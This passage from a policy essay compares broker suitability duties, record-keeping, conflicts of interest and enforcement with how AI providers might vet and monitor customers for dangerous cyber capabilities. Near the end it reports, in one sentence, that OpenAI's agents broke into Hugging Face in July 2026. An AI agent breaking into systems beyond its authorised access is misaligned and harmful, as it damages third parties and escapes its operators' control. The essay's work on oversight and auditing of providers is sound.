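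Publishing a threshold would also let criminals stay just below it. For now, a provider can reasonably compare each customer's usage with the workload they declared and with the usage of similar customers, then ask about unusual figures. Automatic cutoffs would block legitimate customers whose usage has grown, such as a security firm that has won a large contract.

### Whether brokers must keep watching

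A broker normally has no duty to monitor an account after making a recommendation, although FINRA accepts that an agreement, a course of conduct or unusual facts can create one. Under Regulation Best Interest, the broker must tell retail customers in writing whether it will monitor their accounts and, if so, how often. According to the SEC's guide for small firms, a broker who voluntarily reviews an account doesn't take on a duty to keep reviewing it.

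Firms must always monitor their own brokers. Reid & Rudiger's supervisors had to notice that the firm's recommendations were ruining a customer financially, even though they didn't have to check each month whether the shares she had bought the year before still suited her.

An AI duty modelled on this rule would miss most of the danger. The retiree can read her account statements and complain, but an extortionist's intended victims don't know he has an account. A provider is also better placed than a broker to monitor use, because every request to a hosted model passes through its systems. The duty should therefore include monitoring when a customer has access to dangerous capabilities, though the broker's rule seems about right for an everyday chatbot.

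### The records a broker keeps

Under FINRA's risk-based approach to documentation, riskier advice needs more written support, even when the advice is to do nothing. A recommendation to keep a leveraged fund, for example, may well need a written reason.

Brokers have less discretion over customer and trade records. For each individual whose account requires suitability decisions, the firm records basic facts about the customer. It sends the customer this record to verify within 30 days of opening the account and at least every 36 months after that. Under Regulation Best Interest, it keeps the information it collected for at least six years after the account closes or newer information replaces it. Firms also itemise every purchase and sale in each customer's account and keep those ledgers for six years, according to FINRA's *Books and Records Requirements Checklist for Broker Dealers* (2022).

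An examiner can calculate a turnover rate from the ledgers years later, even if the broker never wrote down why he recommended anything. A provider should likewise keep records of why it approved a customer and what the customer then did. The approval records are easy to store for years, but the usage records may contain medical notes, trade secrets and details of unrepaired flaws in other companies' systems.

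### Retention at Anthropic, and the exemptions

Under rules from June 2026, Anthropic kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days. Customers couldn't use those models with zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider doesn't store prompts or answers. After 30 days Anthropic deleted the data automatically, unless its safety systems had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it. Anthropic logged every time an employee looked at the data, and reviewers couldn't alter the log. Anthropic applies its policies for these models wherever it offers them, including on other companies' clouds, so a customer can't avoid them by changing supplier.

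Businesses objected that the data retention requirement kept them from using the best models with sensitive information. By September, Anthropic was retreating from the requirement (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*).

The Cyber Verification Program still requires retention by default, so that Anthropic can detect and limit misuse. But an organisation with an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can use the programme without retention for its internal security work. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that doesn't yet let people review automated safety warnings, the programme is currently open only to exempt organisations.

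Like FINRA's exemption for institutions, such an exemption is weak when outsiders bear the harm. If an employee or a thief misuses a bank's access, the requests the provider retained might be the only evidence. A provider that stores nothing can still block a request as it arrives, but can't later connect it with others. A provider that grants an exemption should at least require the customer to keep its own logs and produce them after an incident.

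Even 30 days of records may be too little to reveal a pattern. Reid and Rudiger usually left one to three months between swaps, so a supervisor with only the last 30 days of trades would often have seen at most one. Similarly, an attacker who takes one step every six weeks would have at most one step on file at a time, unless an earlier one had been flagged. A provider could delete the text after 30 days but keep a short summary for longer, listing the number of machines tested, the type of work and any warnings. The summary would reveal much less about the customer's clients, though even a list of targets may be confidential.

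### Keeping the data in the customer's own storage

A security firm's requests may describe exactly how to break into a clinic that hasn't repaired its systems yet. The firm has probably promised the clinic secrecy, and a provider that stores such requests from hundreds of firms becomes an attractive target for thieves. Refusing to share these requests is therefore a sensible precaution and no sign of bad intentions. But the provider can't distinguish an honest firm from an extortionist without some information about what each does.

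Anthropic plans to compromise with a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Once it is generally available, eligible organisations will be able to keep the data in cloud storage they control. Willing reports that the system should eventually give customers the privacy of zero data retention.

If control over the records lets a customer delete them or refuse to open them, a dishonest customer will do so just when the provider needs them. One workable arrangement might be to check requests automatically as they arrive, keep the text in the customer's storage, and let the provider open a limited part of it after a serious warning. The storage would have to reveal any deletion, and a customer that refused access would lose the relaxed safeguards until it agreed. The customer would get a log of everything the provider read.

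Automated checks would still make mistakes that send some confidential material to the provider's reviewers. This is a drawback, but a smaller one than storing everything with the provider, and customers who can't accept it can use ordinary models.

### Expiring keys and withdrawn access

Some controls limit the damage from misuse that nobody notices. Anthropic currently limits keys for Defense Access to seven days, so a thief who copies one can use it for a week at most. The two higher tiers require customers to disable these keys, and Anthropic recommends a system that gives software short-lived credentials instead.

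Expiring credentials protect against thieves but not against an approved customer whose plans have changed, because that customer can get new ones. Approvals should expire too, perhaps after a year for offensive work. The 36 months brokers have between checks of a customer's details would be far too long for a product that changes every few months.

Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. Narrowing is the most useful of these powers. If the security firm's figures look odd, the provider could move the firm from Red Team Access to Defense Access while asking questions, and the firm could keep analysing malware.

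If the provider alone decides when to suspend access, an honest customer also has little protection. A hospital that lost access while its network was under attack could suffer serious harm. The law could let the provider suspend access immediately in an emergency, but require it to give reasons soon afterwards and have someone who wasn't involved in the decision review it within a few days. The provider might have to withhold some details while it investigated a suspected criminal.

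### When to look at a customer again

**A new model.** Anthropic's tiers cover families of models, and every tier now includes Mythos 5.2 as well as Mythos 5.1, so an approval for one model appears to extend to its successor. This is convenient, but the provider judged the customer against the earlier model's weaker abilities. Repeating every application at each release would be excessive. If the provider finds a large gain in a dangerous ability when it reassesses the model, it could withhold the new version from customers with the weakest evidence until it has checked them again.

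A company keeps its registration, accreditations and published discoveries when it is sold. The extortionist might therefore get access faster by buying an approved security firm than by founding one and waiting a year. The provider should require notice of a sale and suspend offensive access until it knows who the new owner is, who authorises the tests and whether the certified testers are staying. Staff changes matter for the same reason. Anthropic lets customers in its higher tiers add users without reapplying, but only from the team named in the application.

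**A new purpose.** When the security firm moves from clinics to banks, or the clinic wants its agent to renew prescriptions, the original answers no longer describe the work. The customer should apply to add the new use, and the provider should assess it together with everything already approved. A customer who reports a change beforehand deserves a quicker and friendlier review than one whose change the provider discovers from its requests.

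After a security breach, the provider should immediately cancel the customer's credentials and check recent use for signs of the intruder. The provider can restore access once the customer has found out how the intruder got in and fixed the weakness. Customers will be tempted to hide a breach if reporting it means losing weeks of work, so the provider should restore access quickly for those who report promptly and treat concealment as a reason to withdraw access.

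## Preventing conflicts of interest from deciding the result

A provider that judges whether its own customers are suitable loses revenue whenever it rejects an applicant or withdraws access, just as a broker who works on commission earns nothing by telling a customer not to buy. Research on financial advisers suggests that this conflict of interest distorts advice, but also that many advisers believe in the bad advice they give.

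### Trained clients in Boston

In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors posing as clients to financial advisers in the Boston area. Some of the portfolios they presented reflected a mistake that is profitable for advisers, such as chasing investments that have recently done well. Others gave the adviser less to gain, such as portfolios of index funds, which copy a share index and charge very low fees.

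The advisers encouraged return-chasing and pushed actively managed funds, whose managers pick investments and charge more for it, even when the client already had a well-diversified portfolio of low-fee index funds. An adviser who cared only about the client would have discouraged return-chasing and left the index funds alone. The researchers had chosen the portfolios, so the clients' preferences can't explain the pattern. But the advisers' motives remain unclear, because an adviser who wanted higher fees and one who believed in active management would both have told clients to sell their index funds.

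Clients are poor judges of the advice they get. GFLEC (2015), a research centre on financial literacy, cites the Australian regulator's review of advice given to real clients. In that review, 86 per cent of the clients thought their advice was good, but the regulator rated well under a tenth of it good.

### Advice that follows the adviser

Customer-specific suitability is supposed to make advice fit the client. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) tested whether it does, using records from four Canadian firms on more than 10,000 advisers and their 800,000 clients. The records included most of the client information that a suitability rule requires, such as age, income, investment horizon, financial knowledge and risk tolerance. The paper measured how well these facts predicted the share of a client's portfolio in risky assets.

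The least risk-tolerant clients held about 40 per cent of their portfolios in risky assets, and the most tolerant held 80 per cent. But all the client facts together explained only 13 per cent of the variation in this share between clients. Adding the adviser's identity raised the figure to 32 per cent. The risk advisers took with their own money was the best predictor of how much risk their clients took.

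To check whether cautious clients were simply choosing cautious advisers, the researchers followed clients who changed advisers and controlled for each client's unchanging traits. Adding the adviser's identity still raised the explained variation from 30 to 45 per cent. Foerster and colleagues reached the same conclusion in their 2017 published version, which covered 5,920 advisers and 581,044 clients, according to Alpha Architect's *Retail Financial Advice* (2017).

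Clients who took this advice paid about 2.7 per cent of their assets a year in fees, 1.7 percentage points more than in a lifecycle fund, a standard product that moves savers out of shares as they age. Advisers persuaded people to take more risk, which raised their expected returns by an estimated 1.8 per cent a year, but the extra fees offset nearly all of that gain.

Canadian rules already required these advisers to make suitable recommendations, but after filling in a client's profile, the advisers mostly built the portfolio they would have built for any client.

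### Advisers who own the same bad funds

An adviser who knowingly sold poor investments would presumably avoid buying them himself. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2018) examines what advisers bought with their own money. It covers 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients at two Canadian firms between 1999 and 2013.

The advisers invested much as their clients did, trading often, chasing returns and choosing expensive, actively managed funds. Their own funds charged an average of 2.43 per cent a year, compared with 2.36 per cent for their clients' funds. After fees, both groups trailed passive benchmarks by about 3 percentage points a year.

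Advisers kept buying these funds after they left the industry, which suggests that they had not held them only to reassure clients. The average adviser would have earned more by copying his clients' portfolios. Estate agents, by contrast, leave their own homes on the market for longer than their clients' homes and get higher prices, according to earlier research that Linnainmaa and colleagues cite.

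In an earlier draft, *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), the same researchers found that advisers did sometimes make trades that served only themselves, although differences in belief explained most of the variation in what advisers earned. They also warn that advisers in other firms and countries may behave differently, and that a firm could profit from a conflict of interest by hiring people who sincerely believe in expensive products.

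The remedy for bad advice depends on its cause. Paying an adviser differently may improve his advice if he is chasing fees, but if he is mistaken, he will give the same advice for a flat salary until someone corrects or overrules him.

### The British Steel pension transfers

A defined benefit pension pays a guaranteed income for life. Some British savers can exchange one for a pot of invested money, but they can't reverse the decision and the pot may lose value. Since 2015, anyone whose benefits are worth more than £30,000 has had to take regulated advice before transferring. The Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, tells advisers to start by assuming a transfer is unsuitable.

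In 2017 Tata Steel, which was in financial trouble, separated itself from the British Steel Pension Scheme. Members had a few months to decide whether to join a successor scheme, and about 44,000 of them could also take their money out. The sums averaged £365,000. Many members no longer trusted the company, and few had ever used a financial adviser. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the British Steel Pension Scheme* (2022), 7,834 people transferred £2.8 billion.

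One of them, whom the auditors call John, had worked at Tata for 38 years and had a pension worth £600,000. An adviser offered him rugby tickets and a night away if he transferred, and guaranteed that the new pension would not lose money. John signed after two 20-minute meetings, in which the adviser never asked about his finances, his family or his plans for retirement. By 2020 he had lost £80,000.

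The FCA later reviewed 192 files from 28 firms. It judged 47 per cent of the advice unsuitable and 21 per cent suitable. The remaining files contained too little information for it to tell.

Most of the advisers used contingent charging, so they earned a fee only if the client transferred. Across the British market, clients advised to transfer paid about £5,500 on average in 2018 and £6,900 by 2020, while many of those advised to stay paid nothing. The FCA estimates that 79 per cent of the steelworkers who took advice transferred.

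But contingent charging can't be the whole explanation. The FCA reviewed 377 files from the wider market, where contingent charging was also common, and found only 17 per cent of the advice unsuitable. The British Steel advisers were also short of time and often inexperienced. Some gave everyone much the same advice or put too much weight on a member's wish to leave the scheme. In October 2018 the FCA held off banning contingent charges because its evidence did not show that they were the main cause of poor advice, as Ellis reports in *FCA delays decision on DB transfer contingent charging ban*. By 2020 it had changed its mind. Its *PS20/6 Pension transfer advice* calls the arrangement "an obvious conflict of interest", and the ban took effect that October.

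The pensions regulator, the steelworkers' union and the scheme's administrators all told the auditors they had expected compulsory advice to protect members. The advice may instead have harmed them, because it gave a poor decision a professional's approval. In a 2017 survey, 263 of the 288 members who answered the question believed their adviser had their best interests at heart.

### Compensation for the steelworkers

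By early 2022, only a quarter of the people advised to transfer had complained. Some didn't know the advice was bad, and others felt awkward about accusing a local adviser. The FCA then required firms to review their old advice and compensate anyone who had lost money because of it.

Firms and compensation bodies eventually offered £106 million to 1,870 people, an average of about £57,000. Only £8.7 million of this came through the FCA's new redress scheme, compared with an initial estimate of £50 million, according to Pensions Age's *Former BSPS members left 'disappointed' as FCA redress scheme pays out £8.7m*. The price of a guaranteed income had fallen in the meantime, so a transferred pot could replace more of the lost pension. As a result, 70.1 per cent of the people in the redress scheme who had received unsuitable advice were owed nothing, even though their advisers had broken the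 rules, according to the FCA's *British Steel Pension Scheme transfers* (2024).

Many of the firms couldn't pay. Of the 45 firms that the FCA picked for review as high-risk, 17 were in insolvency proceedings by 2022. A compensation fund financed by the rest of the industry took over such claims but capped each payment at £50,000 or £85,000, depending on when the firm failed. By 2022, the caps had cost claimants £18 million. The advisers therefore kept the fees from unsuitable transfers, while other firms and the steelworkers paid for much of the damage.

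The Complaints Commissioner (2026), who investigates complaints about the FCA, concluded in March that steelworkers were still worse off than they would have been without the unsuitable advice. The Commissioner also found that the FCA had identified the conflict in contingent charging in its own work, and that earlier action could have reduced the harm. The FCA implied that these findings depended on hindsight, and declined to revisit its decision to reject the complaints.

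### What the remedies have achieved

Disclosure is the mildest remedy. It leaves clients to allow for the adviser's interest themselves, which was a lot to expect of steelworkers who trusted their advisers and had a deadline.

Regulation Best Interest goes further by requiring US brokers to mitigate their conflicts, but it leaves ordinary commissions in place and relies on each firm to police itself. Reid & Rudiger's excessive trading continued for more than three years after the rule took effect. One small firm is little evidence of how the average broker behaves, but the case shows how weak the obligation is when the people earning the commissions also run the firm.

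Australia banned commissions and other conflicted payments to advisers in 2012, and Britain banned commissions in 2013. US government economists estimated in 2015 that ending conflicted advice would raise returns on retirement accounts by one percentage point a year. Linnainmaa and colleagues expect such reforms to achieve less than governments hope, because many advisers would recommend expensive funds anyway. The British ban stopped advisers from taking commission from the companies whose products they sold, but in the British Steel transfers four years later, advisers could still charge clients a fee that was due only if the transfer went ahead.

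In *Our ban on contingent charging and other remedies in 2020*, a study for the FCA, Bridger, Capuano and Finlayson (2025) evaluated the ban on contingent fees. Advisers now have to charge the same whether or not they recommend a transfer, except for clients in certain personal circumstances. To separate the ban's effect from other changes in the market, they compared firms that had charged contingent fees with firms that hadn't. They estimated that the ban led about 129 firms to stop offering transfer advice within a year of its announcement, and 195 by September 2022. One of their other models showed no statistically significant effect, and they warn that the results are not conclusive. Insurance against claims for bad advice had also become much more expensive.

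The number of people who received full advice roughly halved within a year of the announcement. The FCA had expected fees to fall for people advised to transfer, but they didn't, and people advised to stay paid more than before. The FCA had anticipated some loss of access, so it allowed a short form of advice. Clients who received this and were told not to transfer paid £600 to £900 on average, and many others paid nothing.

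Evidence from Canada suggests that even modest rules can reduce access to financial advice. Foerster and colleagues estimate that new training, capital and reporting requirements for advisers announced there in 2000 made households about 10 per cent less likely to use an adviser.

Bridger and colleagues didn't measure whether the British advice became more suitable, because the FCA decided that a full review of files would cost too much. The available figures are hard to interpret. Transfers fell from 32,452 in the 2019–20 financial year to 22,434 in 2021–22, but the number of people taking advice fell faster, from 58,956 to 36,216, so the proportion who transferred rose from 55 to 62 per cent. Advisers may have been as keen on transfers as ever, or the system may have been working better because the short advice had already turned away the people who should stay.

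The ban also left a longer-term conflict in place. An adviser who charges the same price for either answer may still earn fees for managing the client's money throughout a retirement of 20 or 30 years, but only if the client transfers it.

### What a provider gains by approving or refusing

All of this evidence comes from finance, so it can only suggest how AI companies would behave. A provider's incentives resemble the adviser's long-term conflict because the provider earns little from an application but may earn usage fees for years after approving it. Large customers also help the provider show growth to investors. A cloud platform or software company may bring in thousands of customers at once, so executives may press reviewers to approve it even when its evidence is weak.

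Providers also have reasons to refuse suitable customers, which commission brokers seldom have. A provider may face lawsuits and bad publicity if a tester it approved attacks a hospital, but nobody will know if it turns away an honest tester who would have found the hospital's weakness first. Careful review may also cost more than a small customer will pay, which tempts providers either to refuse small customers or to approve them with almost no review, as Robinhood did. A provider can also refuse an applicant for commercial reasons, because the applicant is building a competing product, and claim that safety was the reason.

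These incentives can produce opposite mistakes about different customers. Suppose that serious misuse would cost outsiders $500 million, and that the provider would bear a tenth of this through lawsuits and lost business. A large security company and an independent tester apply for the same access:

| | Large company | Independent tester |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's profit before review and misuse | $200,000 | $1,000 |
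| Cost of a careful review | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Extra benefit to the customer and its clients | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Chance of serious misuse | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected harm to outsiders | $500,000 | $5,000 |
| Provider's share of that harm | $50,000 | $500 |
| **Provider's expected gain from approving** | **$148,500** | **−$1,000** |
| **Society's expected gain from approving** | **−$201,500** | **$14,500** |

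The provider approves the company and refuses the tester, although society would be better off with the reverse. If the provider were liable for all the harm, it would refuse the company, because it would expect to lose $301,500 by approving it. But it would also have even more reason to refuse the tester. Getting the tester approved would take a subsidy, a cheaper form of review or a rule that limits refusals.

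### Reviewers who don't depend on sales

The staff who decide on access should not report to the head of sales, and salespeople should not be able to edit an application. Kolta got his customers' purchases through because he controlled both. Separation does little if executives can quietly overrule the reviewers, so the provider should record every override, with the executive's name and reasons. OpenAI's warning that a purchase doesn't guarantee access is helpful because a reviewer can cite it when a large customer complains.

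A provider can also make sure that reviewers' pay doesn't depend on how many applicants they approve or how much those customers spend. It shouldn't penalise reviewers only for approving customers who misuse the model, or they will refuse applicants who look unusual. But reviewers who own shares in the company still benefit from its growth, however their bonuses are set. Senior staff probably have the most shares and the most power to overrule others, so their incentives may matter more than the reviewers'.

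If Linnainmaa and colleagues' findings carry over to AI, reviewers with no financial interest will still make mistakes. People who work at an AI company may trust its models too much. An engineer who lets an agent run unsupervised on her own code is sincere when she tells the clinic that it can do the same with patients' messages. But her confidence is poor evidence, because she can check the agent's work on her code but has never worked in a clinic. The remedy is to show reviewers how their past approvals turned out and to involve people who know the customer's field.

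A provider could also use Foerster and colleagues' method to test whether decisions depend on the applicant or on the reviewer, by assigning applications to reviewers at random. If one reviewer approved 90 per cent and another 60 per cent over several hundred applications, differences between the applicants would be unlikely to explain the gap. The provider could then have both reviewers judge the same files and discuss their disagreements. It could also borrow from Mullainathan and colleagues by mixing in invented applications, some with a well-hidden flaw and some that are sound but come from an unprofitable customer.

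### Publishing approval rates

If a provider published how many applicants it approved, some kinds of favouritism would become visible, but readers could learn very little from a single overall rate. A provider that approves 95 per cent of applicants may be careless, or it may have explained its criteria so well that unsuitable people don't apply. The British transfer figures are ambiguous for the same reason.

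It would be more useful for a provider to report separate approval rates for each access tier, for large and small customers, for business partners and other applicants, and for its competitors. It could also report how often executives overruled reviewers and how many approved customers it later removed for misuse. If partners were approved far more often than other applicants with similar evidence, the provider would have to explain why. It would need to combine small groups so that nobody could identify a particular applicant.

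Regulators shouldn't set a target rate. A provider told to approve fewer people could meet the target by encouraging hopeless applications and rejecting them.

### Appeals and outside assessors

An appeal lets an honest applicant challenge a refusal that the provider made out of caution, to save money or to hold back a competitor. It is of little use unless the person deciding it took no part in the original refusal. If the applicant says the provider is suppressing a competitor, that person also needs to come from outside the company.

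British experience suggests that independent appeals find many errors. While firms were reviewing their own pension advice, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, decided 344 complaints from steelworkers and upheld 55 per cent. People with strong cases are more likely to complain, so the firms' error rate across all their decisions was probably lower.

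Appeals correct only wrongful rejections, because a rejected tester will complain but an extortionist won't appeal against his own approval. If appeals were the only check, providers would learn from each successful appeal to approve more people. Somebody therefore also has to re-examine a sample of approvals. The FCA did something similar when it made firms hand over details of every client whose advice they had judged suitable, then told those clients they could ask for an independent review. Of those clients, 179 complained to the ombudsman.

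Outside assessors can re-examine approvals without depending on complaints. In the British Steel case, independent experts reviewed the advice given to 262 clients and found it unsuitable in 166 cases (63 per cent). Firms that reviewed their own advice under the later scheme found 49 per cent unsuitable. The firms may have been more lenient, or the experts may have examined worse advisers.

An assessor whom the provider chooses and pays has a conflict too, since it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh. METR agreed that Anthropic could veto its review, which shows how far a provider's control can extend, although Anthropic didn't use the veto. A regulator could instead choose the assessors and pay them from a levy on all providers. The assessors would need to see refused applications as well as approved ones, so that they could find customers whom a provider had turned away for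 its own convenience.

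## Examining providers and punishing breaches

An outside assessor may discover that a provider approved the wrong customer, but enforcing the duty also requires someone who can demand the provider's files and punish it. In American brokerage, FINRA, the SEC, state regulators and customers share this work.

### Who polices brokers

FINRA handles most examination and enforcement for investment brokers. It oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered people, and its rules require them to hand over documents and answer questions. In 2025 it carried out 970 routine examinations of firms selected by risk. It also worked on more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a particular cause, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026).

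Brokers must pass exams and register with FINRA before they sell securities to the public. Some take a further exam to become principals, who supervise other brokers. FINRA can punish a principal who ignored warning signs, as it did at Reid & Rudiger. Complaints and sanctions go on a broker's public record, which stays with them when they change jobs.

The SEC also brings its own cases, in which it can seek civil penalties and disgorgement, an order to give up the profits of a violation. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the SEC can seek disgorgement without proving that investors lost money, according to Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup* (2026). States have their own securities regulators too, such as the Massachusetts division that pursued Robinhood.

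Private lawsuits play only a small part in enforcing suitability duties. Brokers' contracts usually require customers to take disputes to arbitration, and since 1987 the Supreme Court has enforced such clauses for securities claims. A customer who did reach court would have trouble suing over suitability itself, because courts have generally refused to let people sue for a breach of FINRA's rules, and the SEC said that Regulation Best Interest created no new right to sue. She could allege fraud, but she would have to prove that the broker meant to deceive her or was reckless.

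### Claims that customers bring

FINRA runs the arbitration forum, and its *Dispute Resolution Services Statistics* lists 786 cases in 2025 that alleged an unsuitable recommendation, down from 931 in 2023. Cases alleging a breach of Regulation Best Interest rose from 408 to 528 over the same period. The two counts overlap, because one case can contain several allegations. In the first nine months of 2026 there were 604 suitability cases, about 6 per cent more than in the same months of 2025.

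Those figures concern suitability, but FINRA's figures on outcomes cover all customer claims. Arbitrators decided 240 customer cases in 2025 and awarded damages in 67 of them (28 per cent). In the first nine months of 2026, the share was 24 per cent. PIABA (2026), an association of lawyers who represent investors, argues from such figures that the forum "overwhelmingly favors brokerage firms".

The win rate is weak evidence of bias. Arbitrators decided only 14 per cent of the customer cases that closed in 2025, and firms have good reason to settle the strongest claims before a hearing. The rate also counts cases that arbitrators dismissed early. Customers won 43 per cent (48 of 112) of the cases that reached a hearing of the evidence, in person or by video.

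According to FINRA, 15 of the 61 damages awards (25 per cent) that arbitrators made in 2024 remained unpaid. Those 15 accounted for $22 million of the $59 million awarded (37 per cent), though a single award made up more than half of the unpaid sum. The firms that left awards unpaid were small, with a median of 14 brokers. FINRA suspends firms and brokers who don't pay, but many have already left the industry by then.

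### Sanctions that FINRA imposes

This table combines the annual report with FINRA's *Key Statistics*, which covers 2020 to 2024:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restitution ordered ($ million) | 25.2 | 47.0 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 24.0 | 17.1 |
| Individuals suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 | 235 |
| Individuals barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 | 187 |
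| Firms suspended | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

These totals include everything from forged signatures to late paperwork, and FINRA doesn't say how much of them concerns suitability. One large case can also distort a year's total. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted $75 million in FINRA fines for 2025, up from $59 million. But $26 million of the 2025 total came from a second Robinhood case, over money laundering controls, supervision and disclosure.

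Cases under Regulation Best Interest are the closest to a record on suitability alone, although some concern disclosure or conflicts of interest. FINRA's first case listed on its page *SEC Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI)* dates from October 2022, four months after the SEC's first and more than two years after the regulation took effect. FINRA officials count 21 of their cases in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 44 in 2025, according to ThinkAdvisor. The page lists 25 entries for the first seven months of 2026, with the complaint against Reid & Rudiger and its settlement listed separately.

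The fines are small. Eversheds Sutherland, which counts slightly differently, found 47 cases in 2025 with fines totalling $4.3 million, less than 6 per cent of all FINRA's fines that year. One firm, Webull, paid $1.6 million of this for failures that mainly concerned a disclosure document. Fines in the other 46 cases averaged about $59,000, although some of the brokers also lost their right to work.

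In one of the 2025 cases, a firm's brokers had moved more than 400 customers into accounts that charged for financial planning they were already getting. The firm repaid nearly $600,000 and was fined $100,000. A firm that took $600,000 this way would lose $700,000 if FINRA caught it, so it would profit on average unless its chance of being caught was at least six in seven. This calculation leaves out legal costs and embarrassment, but FINRA can't catch firms that often.

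### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

The SEC brought 583 enforcement actions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026, a fall of 40 per cent in two years. More than half of the 2025 actions came before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, according to the law firm Foley, so enforcement fell more steeply under the new leadership than the annual totals show. Morgan Lewis' *SEC and FINRA Enforcement Trends for Broker-Dealers* (2026) reports that the enforcement division had also lost many staff.

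WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC's leaders say they want to concentrate on fraud, market manipulation and abuses of trust, and that they don't measure success by the number of cases or the size of penalties. An ordinary unsuitable recommendation, made carelessly by a broker who believed in it, doesn't fit those priorities well.

FINRA's disciplinary actions fell from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025 by Eversheds Sutherland's count, even as its cases under Regulation Best Interest rose. Brian Rubin, a partner at the firm, suggests that the total fell because strong markets produced fewer complaints, there are fewer brokerages to discipline, and FINRA now prefers to have firms fix problems, according to Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*. An outside review that FINRA published in June 2026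 would move it further toward having firms fix problems, with 24 recommendations that include time limits on bringing cases and earlier chances for firms to make corrections.

Rubin expects the states to fill the gap, and they may have started. State regulators brought 143 actions naming brokerages in 2025, 66 per cent more than the year before, according to Randall's *SEC and state regulators tighten grip on fraud in fiscal 2026*. Again, these actions cover misconduct of every kind.

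### What a case count measures

The number of cases depends on how many violations brokers commit, how many the regulator discovers and how many of those it pursues formally, so it can fall while violations rise. Suppose brokers commit 1,000 violations in a year, and FINRA discovers a tenth of them and files cases over half of those. It brings 50 cases. If violations double the next year and FINRA still discovers a tenth, but files cases over only a fifth of those, it brings 40 cases, 20 per cent fewer.

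The case counts are also partly arbitrary. Of the 44 cases in 2025, ten have the same case number except for the last two digits, so they apparently came from one investigation. A case can also be counted years after the conduct began, as with Reid & Rudiger's excessive trading, which began in 2018 but counts as a 2026 case. FINRA points out that its formal actions don't include investigations it resolved informally.

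The SEC's decline looks mostly like a change in effort and priorities, since the agency lost staff, its leaders announced new aims, and misconduct is unlikely to have dropped by 40 per cent in two years. FINRA's decline is harder to interpret, because FINRA would bring fewer cases whether it had persuaded firms to fix problems early or had stopped looking for them.

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) uses the public records of all US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 rather than annual case counts. About 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct, such as a regulatory sanction or a customer dispute that ended in a settlement. At some of the largest firms, the share was more than 15 per cent.

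About a third of the advisers with a record of misconduct were repeat offenders, and past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs afterwards, but 44 per cent of those found another job in the industry within a year. The firms that hired them already tended to employ more offenders.

These records omit misconduct that nobody reported, and they include some settlements by advisers who had done nothing wrong. The misconduct they cover also includes much more than unsuitable advice. But a fivefold difference in repeat offending is too large for a few unfair settlements to explain. Many employers hired the offenders even though the records were public.

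### What an examiner of AI providers would need

An examiner of AI providers would need every application, including the refused ones, along with the evidence behind each decision, the reviewer's reasons and any override by an executive. It would also need the usage logs. If the six-person security firm said it tests ten clinics a year, the examiner should be able to check whether the provider noticed requests about a bank.

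The examiner should choose some files at random. FINRA picks firms for routine examination by risk, which works well for finding trouble but gives a poor estimate of how common it is. If an examiner drew 200 approvals at random and found that 10 had no reasonable basis, it could estimate the provider's error rate at 5 per cent, give or take about 3 points. Repeating this every year would show whether compliance was improving, which a count of cases can't do.

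*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, by Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), tested how much an auditor gains from seeing inside a model, asking it more questions and having more computing power. More questions and more computing power helped most in estimating whether small simulated models treated two groups differently. Access to the model's inner workings was decisive in detecting whether a developer had passed off a model's answer to one question as its answer to another.

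The same is probably true of approval files, although the experiments didn't involve any. An examiner who wants to know whether a provider favours large customers mostly needs a lot of files. An examiner who suspects that the provider has tidied up its files needs access to the provider's own systems, because a folder the provider has prepared can't confirm or rule that out.

Providers have so far given outside investigators little access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked in OpenAI's offices for six days, according to Goyal and colleagues. The researchers could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

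### Test applicants

Examiners can learn from a provider's files how it treated past applicants, but to learn how it would treat a competent liar, they have to send test applicants who give convincing false answers.

The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, tested the Nuclear Regulatory Commission this way in 2007. Its investigators invented a company, applied for a licence to hold radioactive materials and received a genuine one within weeks. They then altered the licence and found suppliers willing to sell them more than the original allowed. They also applied to a state regulator, but withdrew when an official said the state would visit the company's premises first. The test exposed a weakness in the Commission's procedure and a strength in the state's that would not have been obvious from the paperwork.

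An AI regulator could test providers by applying for access as an invented security firm with a real registration, a plausible website and a forged client reference. It should also send legitimate but unusual applicants, such as a skilled tester with no accreditation, or providers will learn to pass the test by refusing anyone unusual. The regulator would need legal permission to use false documents, and it would have to end each test once the provider approved the application, before anyone used the access.

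A few tests with fake applicants can't show that a provider's failure rate is low. If a provider catches 20 out of 20, its true failure rate could be as high as about 14 per cent (at the usual 95 per cent confidence). The upper limit falls to about 5 per cent after 60 tests without a failure, and to 1 per cent after about 300. That many tests is impractical for a tier that admits only a few hundred customers, so the examiner would have to rely more on the files.

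### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

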